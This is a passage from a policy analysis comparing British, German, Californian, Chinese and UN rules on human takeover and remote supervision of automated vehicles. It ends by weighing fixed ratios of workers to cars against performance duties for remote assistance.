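Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity ends once the car has issued a takeover request and the time allowed for responding has run out. That time must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't set it in seconds. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if nobody takes over.

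A flexible period fits the evidence on takeover times better than a single number, but the legal change is still abrupt. Someone who was reading a minute earlier becomes fully responsible for the car when the period ends, although drivers in the Leeds simulator study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

The Act softens this a little. A person who has taken over is also immune if the offence results from something the car did beforehand, provided that the person then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to "in the circumstances". For example, if the driver takes the wheel just as the car strays into a bus lane, a court could take into account that the driver had only just looked up.

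Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which in the Act means an organisation, not the individual who responds to the car's requests. PACTS describes the operator's job as overseeing the parts of the journey other than the driving. The Act leaves the detailed licence conditions to regulations, so it does not itself specify how many staff an operator needs or what training they must have.

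The sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity.

### Germany: a supervisor who answers the car

German law gives the user of a Level 3 car less protection. Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2026), an official copy of the Road Traffic Act as of January 2026, treats the person who switches on the automation as the driver even while the car steers itself. The driver may look away but must take over without delay when the car requests it or when obvious circumstances, perhaps a burst tyre, show that the system can no longer be used as intended. The driver therefore has to stay alert enough to notice some problems that the car has not reported.

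For driverless vehicles, the same Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the automation off and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to drive without the supervisor watching it constantly. It may operate only in an area the authorities have approved.

Under the Act, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop in the safest place it can and turn on its hazard lights. This would happen, for example, if a parked lorry blocked the lane and the only way past was across a solid line. The car then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data on the scene. If the data are good enough to judge the manoeuvre and it would not endanger traffic, the supervisor approves it and the car carries it out.

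The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when the car can't find one. The car must check the manoeuvre and reject it if it would endanger anyone. This legal requirement resembles the safeguard that Waymo and May Mobility describe and has the same weakness, because the car can reject only what it detects as dangerous. If the radio link fails, the car must stop by itself.

German law sets no response time in seconds. The supervisor must act "unverzüglich", which German civil law defines as "without culpable delay", both to switch the automation off when the car signals the need and to contact the passengers after the car has stopped itself. A supervisor who was late because they were busy with another car might not be at fault. But the vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, so a shortage of staff would be the company's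 failure.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), the ordinance that fills in the details of the German law, requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. It excludes anyone with more than three penalty points for traffic offences.

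An engineering degree helps in diagnosing a faulty sensor but adds little when judging whether it is safe to cross a solid line. The ordinance partly allows for this by letting a supervisor use helpers who have three years' professional experience with transport or motor vehicles, so one engineer can lead a team of people with more ordinary qualifications. Helpers with a driving licence may approve manoeuvres. All helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

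Germany is stricter during testing. A company testing a driverless vehicle must have a supervisor on site who watches it constantly, the job Uber gave its safety drivers in Tempe.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, considers the rules too burdensome. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it calls the 2022 ordinance a milestone but complains that the move from trials to regular service has stalled. It wants rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow. Some of the cost comes from work outside the control room. Each day before service, staff must test-drive each vehicle and then check its brakes, steering, tyres and sensors. They must also inspect it fully every 90 days.

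### California: deadlines for the company

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant change since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

California's rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, who help a car without driving it, and set training standards for both. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the DMV first proposed requiring a special permit for both, but the final rules require one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence.

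The lighter requirement for assistants makes sense if steering and braking are the main danger. But the worker who wrongly told a Waymo in Texas that a school bus's signals were off would count as an assistant under California's definitions. A permit might not have prevented that mistake, since Waymo already tests its workers, but it would have given the state a way to check the tests.

California sets a 30-second limit for answering first responders' calls, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic message that requires a company's vehicles to leave an area. San Francisco officials had proposed a similar measure in March.

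California police can now issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Depending on their permits, manufacturers must also report collisions, driving system failures and immobilised vehicles.

Reports of immobilised vehicles give the state some indirect evidence of whether a company has enough remote staff. A car can get stuck because workers are slow to answer its request for help, but also because its software or a wheel has failed. To tell these causes apart, the DMV would need to know when each car requested help and when a worker answered.

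The United States has no equivalent national rules. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026 and may include a chapter on remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of documents on vehicle regulation. The public can comment until July 2027.

### China: one officer for at most three cars

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow driverless taxi services to use remote safety officers if the city government approves, but each officer may be responsible for no more than three vehicles. Buses need a driver or safety officer on board, and lorries generally do too.

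Remote safety officers must know the routes and traffic law, and must be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency. The company must retrain them whenever the automated driving functions change. The guidelines don't explicitly require officers to watch their cars all the time, but the company must monitor where each vehicle is and what it is doing, and correct violations promptly. The limit of three cars per officer is easier to understand if officers are expected to monitor the cars as well as respond to requests for help. In the drone studies described earlier, operators who had to manage missions and cameras could also handle only about three drones.

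The guidelines are even stricter if read literally. They allow remote officers only for "fully" autonomous taxis and require an officer on board "highly" automated ones. In China's national classification, "fully" means Level 5 and "highly" means Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis. But cities such as Wuhan have let companies run taxis with nobody at the wheel, so the authorities evidently don't apply the wording literally.

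The three-car limit seems to have loosened in practice without a published change to the rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists no amendment since the ministry adopted the guidelines in November 2023. The guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements but don't mention weaker ones. Yet Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles. It may be relying on local permission, or it may not count its assistants as safety officers.

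Pressure to loosen the limit will grow as fleets grow. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate of 500,000 Chinese robotaxis by 2030. Running them all at once would require about 167,000 officers on duty at one for every three cars, but fewer than 17,000 at one for every 30.

A separate ministry has proposed a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, and public comments closed on 13 April 2026. Sidley describes Chinese regulation as still fragmented, which helps explain how local practice could come to differ from a national limit.

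### What the UN regulation leaves open

The United Nations forum that produced Regulation 157 approved its first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One version, Regulation No. 185, falls under the same 1958 agreement as Regulation 157 and was still pending in early December. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

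The duties fall mainly on manufacturers, who need a system for managing safety, a documented argument that the car is safe, and a way of monitoring it after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes minutes in which the forum's negotiators say they chose to rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that under the new rules some features need a "fallback user" in the car who takes over on request. The car must check that this person is ready, and must stop if nobody responds.

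The provisions on remote workers are much less detailed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which summarises an April proposal, the text refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination (disabling the automation from a distance). It doesn't define remote assistance, so a country that adopts the regulation still has to decide what the workers who provide it must do.

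In October, Britain proposed that the forum define remote assistance and remote driving. It also proposed that the forum consider requirements for what the car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Those requirements, which would cover the main problem in the San Francisco blackout, are part of a second phase of work planned for 2026 to 2028.

Four countries and a European road safety group have also proposed changes to how a car hands control to a person inside it. The car would treat the driver as engaged only after the driver responded appropriately to the handover. It would give up control gradually and take it back if the driver was not controlling the car safely. Regulation 157 lets drivers end the automation without having understood the traffic, and the proposal would close much of that gap. However, the car would have to judge a person's steering within seconds.

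### A blocked road and a busy operator

The rules are easier to compare when applied to one situation, in which a lorry blocks a street, an automated car can't legally get past, and the person who should help is busy. That person may be in a private car, absorbed in a film, or in a control room, dealing with another vehicle.

| Rules | Who must act | By when | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, user-in-charge | The person in the car | The end of the takeover period | The car must cope safely, and the person loses immunity |
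| Britain, no user-in-charge | The licensed operator | Left to regulations | The operator could lose its licence |
| Germany, driverless | The supervisor or a qualified helper | Without culpable delay | The car stays stopped with its hazard lights on, and the keeper could lose its permit |
| California | The manufacturer | 30 seconds to answer a first responder's call | The car stays put, and the manufacturer may have to report it |
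| China, remote officer | The officer responsible for the car | No time stated | The company must follow its emergency plan and suspend service if it can't ensure safety |

The car's own ability to stop is the last safeguard, but a stopped car can block the road. Under the German ordinance, a vehicle must leave the road at once if its stop endangers or obstructs traffic. This applies even if nobody has yet investigated why it stopped, and someone must still be free to arrange it.

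German law also requires the supervisor to do several things after a stop. The supervisor must assess the proposed manoeuvre, contact any passengers and, before the car may continue, establish and record why it stopped and whether it needed to. Suppose assessing the manoeuvre takes 30 seconds, contacting passengers takes one minute, and establishing and recording the reason takes two minutes. One person could then deal with about 17 stops an hour, compared with 120 if the only task were to assess the manoeuvre. Each duty is sensible for a single car, but together they could make the next car wait longer unless the company adds helpers.

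California's deadline starts when a first responder calls, not when the car requests help, so a company could answer every call on time while its cars waited several minutes for an assistant. If no police officer or firefighter needed the road, the only sign of the delay might be a report of an immobilised vehicle.

### Fixed ratios or performance duties?

A fixed ratio is easy to check. An inspector can count the cars on the road and the people on duty without asking for the company's logs. The ratio also limits how long a car can wait in a mass stoppage. If every car requests help once at the same moment, and the workers share the requests evenly, then

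longest wait for a worker = (cars per worker − 1) × time per request

If all of a worker's cars request help at once and each request takes 30 seconds, the last of three cars waits one minute. The last of 43 cars, roughly Waymo's number per worker in February, waits 21 minutes. Such surges are the best argument for limiting the number of cars per worker, because average request rates don't show them.

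The same ratio can be wasteful on an ordinary day. A worker's share of busy time is

busy time = cars per worker × share of time each car needs help

In November 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, disclosed that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, each assistant would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. The upper end of that range is worrying, because performance in the Navy missile experiment described earlier dropped when operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

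An officer with three cars that each needed help 3% of the time would be busy for 9% of a shift. If the officer had to watch the cars for the rest of it, they would be prone to the lapses of attention that Mackworth found in people watching a dial. If not, the company would be paying the officer to wait. At one officer for every three cars, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, instead of about 70. A company that improved its cars enough to halve their requests for help would also still need just as many people under a fixed ratio.

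A set ratio of officers to cars also doesn't guarantee help when the problem can't be solved remotely. More than 100 taxis froze in Wuhan in March 2026. At one officer for every three cars, they would have had at least 34 officers, but if a system failure stopped the cars, as the police said, remote officers could not have freed the passengers.

A performance duty would specify the result and let the company decide how to achieve it. For example, a regulator could require workers to answer 99% of requests within 20 seconds, even in a drill that simulates a blackout, and to stay below a set rate of wrong answers. The company could meet this requirement by adding workers, improving its software or suspending service sooner. The limit on wrong answers is essential because a deadline alone would encourage workers to rush.

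German law already imposes a duty of this kind but sets no numerical requirement. To get an operating area approved, the keeper must show that someone can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automation there at all times. If the keeper can no longer guarantee this, the authority must withdraw the approval.

Regulators need data to enforce numerical duties, but the companies that Senator Markey questioned kept secret how often their cars request help. A company can give such data to a regulator without sharing it with competitors. In Germany, a car's keeper must record when a supervisor approves a manoeuvre, which commands the car receives and how long signals take to travel, and the federal vehicle authority can demand these records. People injured in a crash can also request the data they need for a claim. The German Act's list of required records doesn't expressly include when the car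 requested help, which a regulator would need to calculate waiting times.

Carmakers have welcomed the UN's approach, which lets them choose how to show that a car is safe. Their international association, OICA, expressed the industry's satisfaction with the drafts, according to the minutes of the UN talks. The international motoring federation, the FIA, is more cautious. Its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

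Safety research supports performance duties more strongly than a universal ratio of vehicles to operators. The experiment by Cummings and Guerlain suggests limiting how busy operators are, which depends on the requests they receive as well as the number of vehicles they oversee. But Koopman's warning about pressure to reduce requests applies to regulators as well as managers.

Unions have mostly campaigned for a person in the vehicle. In California, the Teamsters backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human on board heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that American transport unions have also opposed an autonomous vehicle bill because of safety concerns. Unions have an obvious interest in drivers' jobs, but someone on board can move a stalled vehicle without a phone call or a radio link. However,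 an employee on board may not be watching when the software fails, as the Tempe crash showed.

A regulator could start with a ratio of workers to cars and loosen it for companies that meet a performance duty. A new service might begin with one worker for every three cars, then be allowed ten or 30 cars per worker if it reports its request rates, waiting times and errors and passes a surge drill. Companies would then have a financial reason to share the data they now withhold. The regulator would have to repeat the check after major software changes, because an update like Waymo's in August 2025 can make a car worse at a task it used to handle.
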